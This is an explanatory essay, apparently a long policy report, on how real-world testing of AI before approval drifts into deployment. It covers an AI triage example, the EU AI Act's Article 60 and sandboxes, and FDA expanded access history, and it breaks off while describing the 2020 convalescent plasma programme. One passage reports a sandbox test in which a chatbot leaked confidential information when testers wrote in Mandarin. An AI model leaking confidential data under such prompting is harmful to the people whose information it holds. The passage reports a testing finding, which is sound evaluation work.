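# When Real-World Testing of AI Before Approval Becomes Deployment

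## What separates a real-world test from deployment?

Companies and public bodies often test a new product on real people before it is approved for general use. Drug makers run clinical trials, financial firms run tests under a regulator's supervision, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems in hospitals, on roads and among the users of their apps. Such a test can find faults that laboratory tests would miss. It can also continue and include more people until it is no different from an ordinary launch, except that it is still called a test.

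In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department wants to try an AI triage tool that uses a patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to suggest how urgently a doctor should see them. The hospital and the vendor agree to test it on 500 patients over three months. The test goes well enough, and nobody switches the tool off. The night shift starts to use it, then a second site does. Nurses who join in the second year learn triage with the tool already on the screen. Two years after the start, it handles 40,000 patients, although nobody ever decided to adopt it.

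Approval is the decision or formal check that must come before anyone may sell a product or use it generally. The hospital's first three months were pre-approval real-world testing: use on real people or in a real setting, to learn about the product, before approval or before its evaluation is complete. Deployment is supply for ordinary use, where the use itself is the aim. After two years, the hospital has de facto deployment. Staff may still call the tool a pilot, but it has the scale, duration and purpose of deployment. This happened through scope creep, the growth of a test beyond its original users, duration, purpose or data use without a fresh decision to allow it. The missing decision matters more than the growth, because if the hospital had studied the first 500 cases and then voted to extend the test to 5,000, it would have been running a larger test without scope creep.

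### Why laboratory results are not enough

The hospital could have avoided trouble by judging the tool on old records alone, as much of the research on AI triage does. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, all of them retrospective. In each, the researchers ran a model over past visits and compared its predictions with what had happened. Results ranged from 0.642 to 0.991 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only five studies tested the model on data from elsewhere, and only three reported calibration, meaning whether patients with a predicted risk of 10% come to harm about 10% of the time. The review found no prospective or randomised trials, though its search may have missed some.

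Old records also can't show how staff will respond to the tool. A nurse may ignore it, or may accept a bad suggestion because a computer made it, an error that researchers call automation bias. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that appears only once people act on the output. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, a model later trained on that record may learn that similar patients were never in much danger.

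The gap also exists outside medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study it cites, covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) attributes part of the gap to test scenarios that are too simple and too clean. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), describes a chatbot tested in an international pilot run from Singapore. The chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin.

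Developers, regulators and buyers all have good reasons to want a real-world test. Developers can find faults and perhaps reach the market sooner. Regulators can see how a product behaves before they settle the rules for it. Buyers need the evidence too. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that the heads of organisations now make high-stakes decisions about AI without dependable evidence from their own organisations.

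*Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* distinguishes retrospective studies and live clinical use from an intermediate step, "silent" deployment, in which a tool makes predictions in real time but nobody acts on them. The triage hospital could have started this way at little risk to patients. It would have learned whether the ratings were accurate for the patients actually arriving that day, but it would have needed to run the tool live to learn what happens once nurses can see the ratings.

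However, a live test supports only narrow conclusions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats a test's users, environments and conditions as part of the claim, so any wider conclusion needs new evidence. If the hospital's 500 patients all came to one site by day, their results are weak evidence about the night shift at another site, and weaker still about a family doctor's surgery. None of the 22 triage studies tabulated in *AI Triage in Primary Care* tested AI triage in primary care on real patient data. Scope creep is therefore a problem of evidence as well as permission, because each new group of patients takes the tool further from what anyone has measured.

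### Drug trials and regulatory sandboxes

Drug regulation allows more people to be exposed to a drug only as more is learned about it. A US drug maker must first send its animal data and study plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them and can block the trial. Phase 1 then gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people over several months to find out what dose the body tolerates and what the side effects are. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients with the disease and gathers more evidence on safety and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years, and should show whether the drug works. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% past phase 2 and 25–30% past phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred that start will clear all three. The maker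 of a drug that does can then apply for approval based on the results. The FDA's default used to be two convincing trials. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that draft guidance of June 2026 would change this to one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

A regulatory sandbox is a looser kind of scheme, in which a regulator supervises limited testing of a new product, sometimes with rules relaxed. The idea spread from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs the best-known example. The OECD acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Some sandboxes waive rules for a time, some offer only legal advice, and some supply data and computing facilities. Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes the usual pattern as four to twenty organisations,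 a testing period of three months to two years, and often a final report by the regulator. A waiver applies only within the regulator's own jurisdiction, so a company that Utah excuses from a state rule still has to obey federal law and the law of California.

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed phases for testing health care AI similar to those for drugs, with an early stage, a late stage and follow-up after adoption. But developers keep updating AI models, whereas a drug stays the same molecule from phase 1 to the pharmacy. A randomised trial can take years, and Fosset and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date when the result arrives. That is a fair argument for faster and more continuous testing, but anyone who doesn't want to finish a test can also use it.

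### Six questions

The answers to six questions, taken together, usually determine whether a test has become deployment. No single number is enough. A phase 3 trial may expose thousands of people for years and still plainly be a test. A clinic that uses an unproven tool on only ten patients a week is deploying it if the clinic has no plan to stop or to study the results.

The number of people a test exposes should depend on what the testers need to find out. Suppose the triage tool makes a disastrous mistake with one patient in 2,000. A test on 500 patients has only about a 22% chance of including even one such case, so finding none would be little reassurance. Among 40,000 patients, about 20 would suffer the mistake. A larger test might well have been justified here, but only if it was planned and someone was counting the errors. The hospital has gone to thirteen times the upper size of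 an ordinary phase 3 trial with no such plan and nobody counting.

It also matters whether the test has an end date and what happens on that date if nobody acts. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the US rules for studies of unapproved medical devices, require a plan that states the study's duration and forbid sponsors to prolong the study unduly. The hospital also had an end date, but the tool kept running by default, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether to stop it. If the software had locked itself after three months, someone would have had to decide to keep using it.

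A test also differs from deployment in its aim, which is to learn rather than to serve patients and earn money. US law enforces this distinction partly by restricting sales and charges. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the equivalent rules for drugs, a company may not test market an unapproved drug, and if the FDA lets it charge patients, it may generally recover only its direct costs. Motives do mix, since patients join trials hoping for treatment and every sponsor hopes to sell something eventually. A more practical check is whether the next patient's data could change anyone's mind about the tool. In the first three months, staff at the hospital compared the tool's ratings with those of experienced nurses. Two years on, the tool rates every patient, there is no comparison group, and the vendor charges for the tool. Even if the hospital watched its death rates closely,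 it could not tell whether the tool had changed them. Fosset and colleagues likewise argue that monitoring without a comparison can signal a problem but cannot show its cause.

One difference is whether the people affected have agreed. The device rules require informed consent and review by an ethics board even for studies of lower-risk devices. If a study needs an exception from consent, the FDA must authorise it in writing beforehand. The first 500 patients at the hospital might have signed a form that explained the test and let them refuse. The other 39,500 came for treatment, and nobody told them that the system ordering the queue was unproven, which a patient with chest pains is in a poor position to ask about.

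It is harder to say whether the effects can be undone, because a wrong rating is easy to correct but its consequences may not be. A nurse can overrule the tool in seconds, but if nobody does and a man having a heart attack waits three hours, correcting the rating later won't undo the harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, on software that guides surgeons during gallbladder removal, offers a sensible rule that the closer an AI output comes to an irreversible act, the stronger the evidence for it should be. It also becomes harder for the hospital to stop using the tool. After three months it could have returned to manual triage the next morning, but after two years it would have to retrain staff who have never worked without the tool, which makes it harder to accept evidence that the tool works badly.

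The last question is whether a bad result could stop the test. A stopping rule is a condition, set before the test starts, that ends or suspends it. The hospital might have agreed to halt if the tool gave a low priority to more than 2% of patients who later needed intensive care. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" on a drug trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk. For certain high-risk devices, the sponsor must promptly end the study once the data show that approval cannot be justified. By the triage tool's second year, there is no threshold, nobody is collecting the figures, and nobody has the authority to switch it off. An exercise that no result could end is not a test, so this is probably the most informative of the six answers.

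### Three meanings of "pre-approval"

For a drug, "before approval" means before the FDA approves it, but for AI the phrase has three meanings, and any of them could apply to the triage tool.

In some fields, the law requires an authority's permission before a product can be sold. If the tool is a medical device that needs the FDA's approval, its first three months fall under the device rules, but its next two years would be very hard to reconcile with them.

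Elsewhere, makers check their own products. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, and in most cases the provider assesses its own system. For those systems, "before approval" means before the provider has completed its assessment. The law still sets a point at which testing should end and supply begin, but a system can reach that point without outside review.

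Many AI models face no such requirement. Suppose the nurses had typed symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot that its developer had released as a "preview". For that chatbot, "pre-approval" can only mean before the developer has finished its own evaluations, and the developer decides what counts as finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Something will always be left to evaluate, so a developer can truthfully keep calling a product unfinished long after millions of people have come to rely on it.

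## Where does EU law draw the line?

Under the EU's AI Act, a three-month trial of the triage tool could not lawfully turn into two years of ordinary use, at least once the whole Act applies. Article 2(8), in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A vendor that only runs its model on last year's patient records therefore has no duties under the Act until it starts testing the model in the emergency department.

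Article 3(57) of the AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The test must aim to gather reliable data and to check the system against the Act's requirements. It does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, as long as it meets all the conditions of Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them.

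"Putting into service" means supplying a system to its user for first use for its intended purpose. A vendor does exactly that when it installs a triage tool in an emergency department, and only that proviso keeps the installation from counting as putting the tool into service. The Act has no third category for a pilot that runs past its plan, so if the test breaks a condition, the vendor has put a high-risk system into service. It should then have had a risk management system, technical documentation, arrangements for human oversight and a completed conformity assessment before the first patient arrived. It probably has few of these, because the test was supposed to show whether the tool could pass.

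The wording does not distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones. Under a literal reading, a vendor that registered its test a week late is in the same position as one that ran it three years too long. Article 60 has applied only since 2 August 2026, so it is not yet clear how literally the authorities will read it. Article 76 also gives them milder options. If they have grounds to think a test breaks the conditions, they can suspend it, end it or require changes.

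A free beta can be a launch, whatever the company calls it, because supply in the course of business counts as making a system available whether or not anyone pays. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so its conditions and protected status don't apply when a company tries an ordinary chatbot on the public outside a sandbox. On the plain wording, the company has launched the chatbot.

### Article 60, step by step

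The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, policing and emergency triage. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and vehicles, and AI used as a safety component of these products can also be high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, as amended in 2026, gives the conditions for testing such systems outside a sandbox.

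The vendor first writes a real-world testing plan, which sets out the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, locations, participants and duration. The vendor then submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. Article 60 permits testing only in accordance with the plan, which makes the plan the Act's most direct barrier to scope creep. If the hospital's plan covers 500 patients at one site by day, using the tool on the night shift or at a second site would put the whole test's status at risk. But the Act sets no maximum number of people and doesn't require a comparison group. A vendor could propose 40,000 patients from the start, and it would be up to the authority to ask why the test needs so many.

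The authority has 30 days to answer. If it does not, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, where the vendor must wait for a decision. US drug trials have a similar default but also need an ethics board's approval, whereas Article 60 leaves ethical review to other EU or national law. Tacit approval is a weak safeguard when the authority is new and short of staff, because a test on patients could begin before any official has read the plan.

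Next, the vendor must register the test in an EU database. Springlex's *Annex IX* (2024) reproduces the list of required details, which include an identification number for the test, the names of the vendor and the organisations taking part, and a brief description of the system and its purpose. Under Article 71, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry for a real-world test unless the vendor agrees to make it public. Tests by police and border agencies go into a secure section of the database, and tests on critical infrastructure go into national registers.

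A test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The vendor can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The extension does not need fresh approval, although an authority that disliked the explanation could still inspect the test. A one-year maximum is still firm by the standards of AI pilots, and the triage tool would have passed it with another year to run. The text does not specify whether the vendor could then submit a new plan for a slightly different version of the same tool. If an authority kept approving such plans, it would allow the prolonged testing that the time limit is meant to prevent.

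Several conditions assign responsibility for the test and protect patients. A vendor from outside the EU needs a legal representative inside it. The vendor must give the hospital instructions and all the information relevant to its decision to take part, and the two must sign an agreement setting out their responsibilities. Both must have qualified people overseeing the test, with the training and authority to intervene. Patients must give informed consent under Article 61, and those who are vulnerable because of age or disability must be appropriately protected.

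It must also be possible to "effectively" reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is a strong protection when a tool sorts job applications, because the employer can reconsider them. It is weaker in an emergency department, because the condition covers the system's output, not its effects. A cautious authority could read "effectively" as requiring that someone has time to reverse a patient's priority rating before it does harm, which would probably mean a nurse checking every low-priority rating as it appears.

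The vendor must report any serious incident, meaning one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. It needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way, which can mean disabling it remotely. These duties are not quite a stopping rule, because Article 60 does not make the vendor set a threshold in advance. If the tool slightly underrates many patients, each resulting delay might look like ordinary bad luck, and nobody would report an incident unless someone was comparing the ratings with outcomes.

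The authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning. When the test ends, the vendor must report the final outcomes to the authority. The vendor remains liable under ordinary EU and national law for any damage the test causes, so approval of the plan, whether explicit or tacit, is not in itself a defence against an injured patient's claim.

The police may test an AI system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome negatively affects those people and that the police delete their personal data afterwards. For example, officers could hardly collect a signature from everyone who walks past a camera. But an arrest based on a match would be a negative effect, and so, arguably, would being stopped and questioned by mistake. Read strictly, the condition limits such tests to something like a hospital's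 "silent" deployment, in which nobody acts on a match. The Act's bans on certain AI practices still apply during any test.

### Inside and outside a sandbox

A vendor can instead apply to test its system in a regulatory sandbox. The two routes overlap, because Article 76 requires the authorities to check that real-world tests in a sandbox also comply with Article 60. The routes differ mainly in how long a test may last, how much help the vendor gets and who learns from the result.

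| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Vendor and authority agree a sandbox plan, which includes the testing plan | Vendor submits a testing plan, and the authority approves it or stays silent |
| Duration | Depends on the project; the authority may extend it | Six months, plus six more if the vendor gives notice |
| Authority's role | Guidance, supervision and help with finding risks | Inspections and checks |
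| Reporting | The authority writes an exit report on each project and publishes at least an abstract of its annual report | The vendor registers the test and notifies the authority of its outcomes |
| Fines | None under the Act if the vendor follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | No equivalent protection |
| Liability for damage | Vendor | Vendor |

Sandbox tests have no fixed maximum length because authorities may waive the six-month limit. They may also waive the condition on protecting vulnerable people, which is harder to justify. There are good reasons to be flexible about time. A trial of traffic management across a city may need several years, and a company that had to stop after one would learn little about winter accidents or about drivers who change their routes. The danger is that a sandbox test could go on indefinitely, but someone outside the company has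 to agree to each extension. Scope creep is defined by the absence of such a fresh decision. Outside a sandbox, the limit is stricter, but the vendor can decide on the first extension itself.

How well the flexible version works will depend on the authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may have far more resources than others, and that companies might choose the less strict sandboxes. Competition for companies could push authorities to grant generous extensions.

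The AI Act's protection from fines makes little difference during a test, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system reaches the market. The protection could matter more under other laws. Data protection law applies as soon as the vendor handles personal data, but if the data protection authority has helped to supervise the sandbox and given guidance, the Act also bars it from imposing administrative fines. Some lawyers doubt that the Act can restrict another regulator's powers in this way.

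Guidance is the better reason to enter a sandbox. The authority must help the vendor identify risks and explain what the Act requires, and the vendor can later use the exit report as evidence in its conformity assessment. The report does not guarantee a pass, and it can be published only if both sides agree. Outside a sandbox, the authority mainly polices the test. It does not have to advise the vendor or tell other regulators or companies what it learned, and it writes no exit report.

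Tests outside sandboxes therefore work mainly as a last step before the market. Recital 141 of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents the separate regime as a way to speed up the development and marketing of high-risk systems. The definition in Article 3(57) still requires that the test gather data and check conformity, so a vendor cannot lawfully use it as an early sales period. But a company that chooses this route probably believes its product is nearly finished, and it has less reason to welcome a result that would send the product back to development.

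### Rules that are still missing

The Commission must adopt detailed rules for this framework in two implementing acts, one on how sandboxes operate and the other on what a real-world testing plan has to contain.

The European Commission invited comments on its draft sandbox rules until 13 January 2026 (*Regulatory Sandboxes*), and the European Data Protection Supervisor still treated them as a draft in its formal comments of 6 March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A committee that oversees implementing acts must also consider them before adoption, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. There is no clear sign that the Commission has adopted the rules since, and it does not appear to have adopted the act on testing plans either.

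The second gap is more serious for anyone planning a test now. Under Article 60, the plan determines what a vendor may do, but the only guide to its contents is a one-sentence definition. The definition includes the population and the period but does not specify how precisely the vendor must describe them. If a plan covered "patients attending partner hospitals", the vendor could expand the test a great deal and still comply with the plan.

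### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Some of the changes make real-world testing available to more products. Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. It now also covers high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. Any existing rules on testing those products still apply.

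The new *Article 60a* covers AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include vehicles, aircraft and, since the same regulation moved it there, machinery. Each member state may choose whether to allow tests of AI in these products, but must first adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. Most of Article 60's conditions carry over, including those on the time limit, consent, incident reports and liability. The vendor and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. However, the conditions that carry over do not include registration or reversible outputs. Reversibility would be hard to require of a lorry that brakes by itself, but without it, protection depends more on the other safeguards.

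The drafters seem to have missed a cross-reference. Article 3(57) still gives protected status only to tests that meet Article 57 or 60, not Article 60a. This may not matter much in practice, because the Act's ordinary duties mostly do not apply directly to Section B products, which have their own safety laws.

The regulation also gave member states an extra year to set up their sandboxes. Each must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The Commission's AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Testing outside sandboxes has been possible since August 2026, so in countries without a sandbox, this less supervised route is the only one for now.

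The largest change was to delay the requirements for high-risk systems. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

### Selling is easier than testing, for now

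The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of the companies that supply and use them. Articles 57, 60 and 76 are in other chapters, and the amended Article 113 does not postpone them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the measures supporting innovation start in August 2026 and the high-risk obligations in December 2027 and August 2028.

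Until those dates, the AI Act attaches fewer conditions to selling a high-risk system than to testing one. A vendor that tests its triage tool under Article 60 must submit a plan, wait for an answer or for 30 days to pass, register the test, obtain each patient's consent and stop within a year. The Act requires none of these steps if the vendor sells the tool to the same hospital instead. The articles on conformity assessment are not formally postponed, but the requirements a system is assessed against are. The vendor must still avoid the banned practices and follow any transparency rules that apply to its product. Medical device law and data protection law also remain in force, and they may be demanding for a triage tool. A program that ranks job applicants may face far fewer legal requirements.

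The Commission's timetable suggests that Article 60 already covers some systems. A lawyer could object that it covers none yet, because no system is formally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Even if that is right, the imbalance would disappear only because tests would be free of conditions too.

This gives a vendor in the EU a reason to call its pilot a deployment, the opposite of the triage hospital, where everyone still called the deployment a pilot. It also weakens the penalty built into Article 3(57). A test that breaks a condition loses its protected status and counts as an ordinary launch, but until December 2027 an ordinary launch carries almost none of the duties that would deter vendors from breaking the conditions. The authority can still stop the test, and national penalties may apply to breaches of the Act. A vendor that never described its project as a test avoids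 even the argument over whether it met the conditions for one.

Selling early also brings an exemption that outlasts the deadline. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. (The Commission's FAQ still gives the old cut-off of August 2026.) According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully supplied one unit can go on supplying others of the same type and model. A lawful test does not count as supply, so it does not qualify for the exemption. For example, a company that begins a year-long test of an unproven triage tool in June 2027 must meet every requirement before it can sell the tool in 2028. A company that sells an equally unproven tool to a single hospital in November 2027 can keep selling that design without a conformity assessment under the Act.

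Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030. For everyone else, the exemption has no end date. How much it helps depends on what counts as a significant change, which the amended article does not define. Developers who update their models every few months will want a narrow definition.

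## Has FDA expanded access turned into ordinary treatment?

US drug regulators have faced this problem for far longer than the EU's AI authorities. For decades the FDA has let some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside clinical trials when no approved treatment is likely to help them. The agency calls this expanded access, and many doctors call it compassionate use. Its main purpose is to treat the patient, and in that respect it resembles deployment from the first dose.

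FDA expanded access rarely becomes ordinary treatment, since nearly all requests are for a single patient. But a few programmes have given unproven treatments to tens of thousands of people, and the largest enrolled 21 times as many patients as its original plan allowed.

### How the rules limit expanded access

The current expanded access rules took effect on 13 October 2009, according to FDA guidance. Under the eCFR, the FDA must determine three things before it allows any request: that the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and that supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could lead to its approval.

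The rule against interfering with trials protects future patients. In a randomised trial, some volunteers get a placebo or an older treatment. If anyone can get the new drug elsewhere, few people have a reason to take that chance, and the trial may never recruit enough volunteers to show whether the drug works.

The other conditions depend on the size of the programme.

| | One patient | Intermediate-size group | Widespread treatment |
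|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The doctor judges that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease | Enough safety data to justify a trial of about the same size, and some sign that the drug works or plausibly could | Usually phase 3 or strong phase 2 data; possibly less if the disease is immediately life-threatening |
| Link to trials | The FDA finds that the patient cannot get the drug through another study or programme | If a trial exists, the company explains why these patients cannot join it | A controlled trial is under way or all trials are complete, and the company is actively seeking approval |
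| Limits | Generally one course of treatment, then a written summary for the FDA | The FDA reviews each year whether the programme should continue | The company monitors the programme; the rules set no maximum number of patients |

The FDA sensibly expects a supplier to know more about a drug when more people will take it. When many doctors request the same drug, the FDA can ask the company to combine the requests into a group programme, and as the group grows it can ask for an application for widespread treatment. However, no set number of patients triggers the move to a larger programme. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Let It Grow*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's guidance, explains that any number above one could suit an intermediate-size programme, and that companies should consult the agency as numbers rise. The FDA also requires the least evidence for the most desperate patients, who are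 the most likely to demand a drug in large numbers.

As with a trial, a programme can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the agency can let it start sooner. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the paperwork must follow within 15 working days. The treating doctor takes on many of the duties of a trial investigator, such as reporting side effects and making sure an ethics board reviews the treatment.

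The FDA's limits on charging also apply to expanded access, which makes it hard for companies to turn it into early sales. Written permission to charge lasts up to a year at a time. To charge for widespread treatment, a company must first show that its trials have enough volunteers and that development is progressing, and state what it plans to achieve in the next year. For group programmes, it can recover monitoring and administrative costs as well as its direct costs. An independent accountant must approve the figures. These limits have little effect when a company gives the drug away or the government pays, and the largest cases involved one or the other.

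### Thalidomide, before expanded access existed

Before 1962, an American company needed very little permission to try a drug on people. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but a drug counted as approved if the FDA did not respond within 60 days (Levi, 1991, *Unproven AIDS Therapies*). The rules for drugs still under investigation were looser. A company could supply such a drug only to "experts" for "investigational use", but the rules defined neither term (Nichols, 1991, *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*). In practice, any doctor who signed a statement could get the drug.

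Richardson-Merrell planned to sell thalidomide in the US under the name Kevadon. While the FDA was considering its application, the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those later reported having babies with deformities.

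The company called all this clinical testing. In *Thalidomide and FDA*, a 2010 radio discussion on The Diane Rehm Show, one guest recalled that doctors gave out the pills and asked patients how they felt, with no control group. Nobody knew how much of the drug was in the country. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, which calls the distribution a promotion scheme, puts the eventual total at 5 million doses, though that figure is less well documented.

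A test like this could hardly detect the drug's worst effect. On average, each doctor had about 17 patients on thalidomide, and there was only one known pregnancy for every six doctors. A doctor who delivered one baby with malformed limbs would have had little reason to suspect the pills. Someone had to collect the doctors' reports to see the pattern, and the company had not set up its test to do that.

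Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, and the FDA's approval requirement had kept thalidomide off the market. But about 20,000 people had already taken the drug, because hardly anything limited what a company could do before approval.

In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported the link between thalidomide and birth defects, and three months later Congress voted unanimously to change the law. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Nichols points out that the new law did surprisingly little about testing itself, apart from requiring investigators to obtain consent. The FDA's own regulations did more, and since 1963 have required companies to send the agency an application before a drug's first trial.

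The FDA deliberately allowed exceptions for emergencies. For the next two decades, a doctor with a dying patient could phone the agency to ask for an experimental drug, and an official would decide each case without a written policy. This was quick, but it favoured patients whose doctors knew which drugs were in development. It also let some ineffective or toxic drugs spread, including DMSO, which reached many people whose illnesses did not justify the risk.

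In the 1970s, companies began running "open-label" safety studies alongside their controlled trials, and thousands of patients got experimental drugs this way. The companies had to collect safety data, but many observers believed the main purpose was treatment.

### ddI, 1989–1991

By the late 1980s, people with AIDS had one approved antiviral drug, AZT, which many could not tolerate. In 1987 the FDA had issued formal rules for widespread treatment with unapproved drugs, but patient groups complained that the rules required almost as much evidence as approval did. The activist group ACT UP proposed a "parallel track". As soon as a drug's efficacy trials began, the drug would also be offered to people who could not join a trial.

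Levi, who interviewed many of the people involved, describes how quickly the government gave way. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute responsible for AIDS research, had feared that wider access would ruin the trials. But in June 1989 he endorsed the parallel track in a speech, without warning the FDA or most of his own researchers. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, was under attack in Congress and saw AIDS activists as some of his few remaining supporters. He pressed his staff to move fast, and some of them felt the deadlines undermined their duty to base decisions on sound data.

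The first candidate was didanosine, or ddI, made by Bristol-Myers. The company and the FDA wanted a narrow release, while activists wanted the drug available to anyone willing to take an informed risk. They agreed to offer it to people with no other options. On 28 September 1989 the government announced three trials totalling 2,600 patients, and two programmes for people who could not join the trials. One programme was for patients who could not tolerate AZT, and the other was for those who were getting worse despite taking it.

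Bristol-Myers had finished only phase 1 trials of ddI when the drug was released. The trade publication Pink Sheet described the release as the FDA's first attempt to distribute an unapproved AIDS drug widely during early testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*, the company supplied ddI free, but patients had to pay for their doctors and laboratory tests.

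By June 1990, more than 9,000 patients had received ddI through expanded access and only about 1,000 had joined the trials, according to figures from the company's head of ddI research in Pink Sheet's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*. Expanded access had started several weeks earlier, so the comparison is a little unfair. Fauci complained that the access programme had ddI while the trials, which had been ready to begin, had none. Pink Sheet quoted him as calling this "diametrically opposed to parallel track". In the same discussion, another speaker argued that the trials had recruited at least as quickly in their first six months as any earlier AIDS trials. Both could be right. The trials were delayed at the start, but we can't tell from that how many people would have joined them if they had been the only way to get the drug.

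In March 1990, newspapers reported that patients in the access programme were dying at a much higher rate than patients in the trials. One Harvard academic called the death rates a disgrace. The FDA, the company and patient advocates replied that people in the programme had been sicker to begin with, which was plausible because it admitted people who were too ill for a trial. But the programme had no control group, so nobody could tell from its data whether this explained the higher death rate. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Dear Doctor Letter Will Warn of DDI-Associated Pancreatitis* reports another difference between the two groups, raised by Larry Corey, a leading AIDS trial researcher. He said most of those enrolled would probably be people who could afford private doctors, because patients had to pay for their medical care. The draft policy for the parallel track gave nobody the money or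 responsibility to measure the track's effects.

The FDA approved ddI on 9 October 1991, according to *Tribute to John C. Martin at the Twentieth Anniversary of the Breakthrough*. *Rates and risk factors for adverse events associated with didanosine* (1994) reports that 21,198 patients received the drug through the access programme. That is about eight times the number planned for the trials.

This was close to deployment in scale and purpose. But unlike with thalidomide, patients had to show that they had run out of alternatives, and controlled trials were running at the same time. The programme may have slowed those trials somewhat, but it did not replace them. It also had a natural end, when the FDA approved the drug two years later.

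### Convalescent plasma, 2020

Convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, contains their antibodies. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors hoped it would help patients who were still ill, and they began to request it one patient at a time. One institution in New York submitted 45 emergency applications in two weeks. The FDA centre that regulates blood products received 6,292 emergency requests for individual patients in the 2020 fiscal year, up from 141 the year before, according to FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. Most of these were probably for plasma.

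The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, set up a national programme to replace this paperwork. Enrolment opened on 3 April 2020 and the first transfusion followed four days later, according to *The Role of Disease Severity and Demographics in the Clinical Course*. Its organisers later described the programme in *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). Any hospital and any licensed US doctor could take part. Adult patients qualified if they were in hospital and had severe Covid-19 or were at high risk of it, and there were no exclusion criteria. The programme did not train local staff, inspect their work on site or require a minimum level of antibodies in the plasma, and it had no control group.

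The original plan was for 5,000 patients. The programme enrolled 8,719 in April alone, 39,321 in July, and 105,717 by its close on 23 August. About 94,000 of them received plasma, and BARDA, a federal agency that funds medical responses to emergencies, covered most of the cost.

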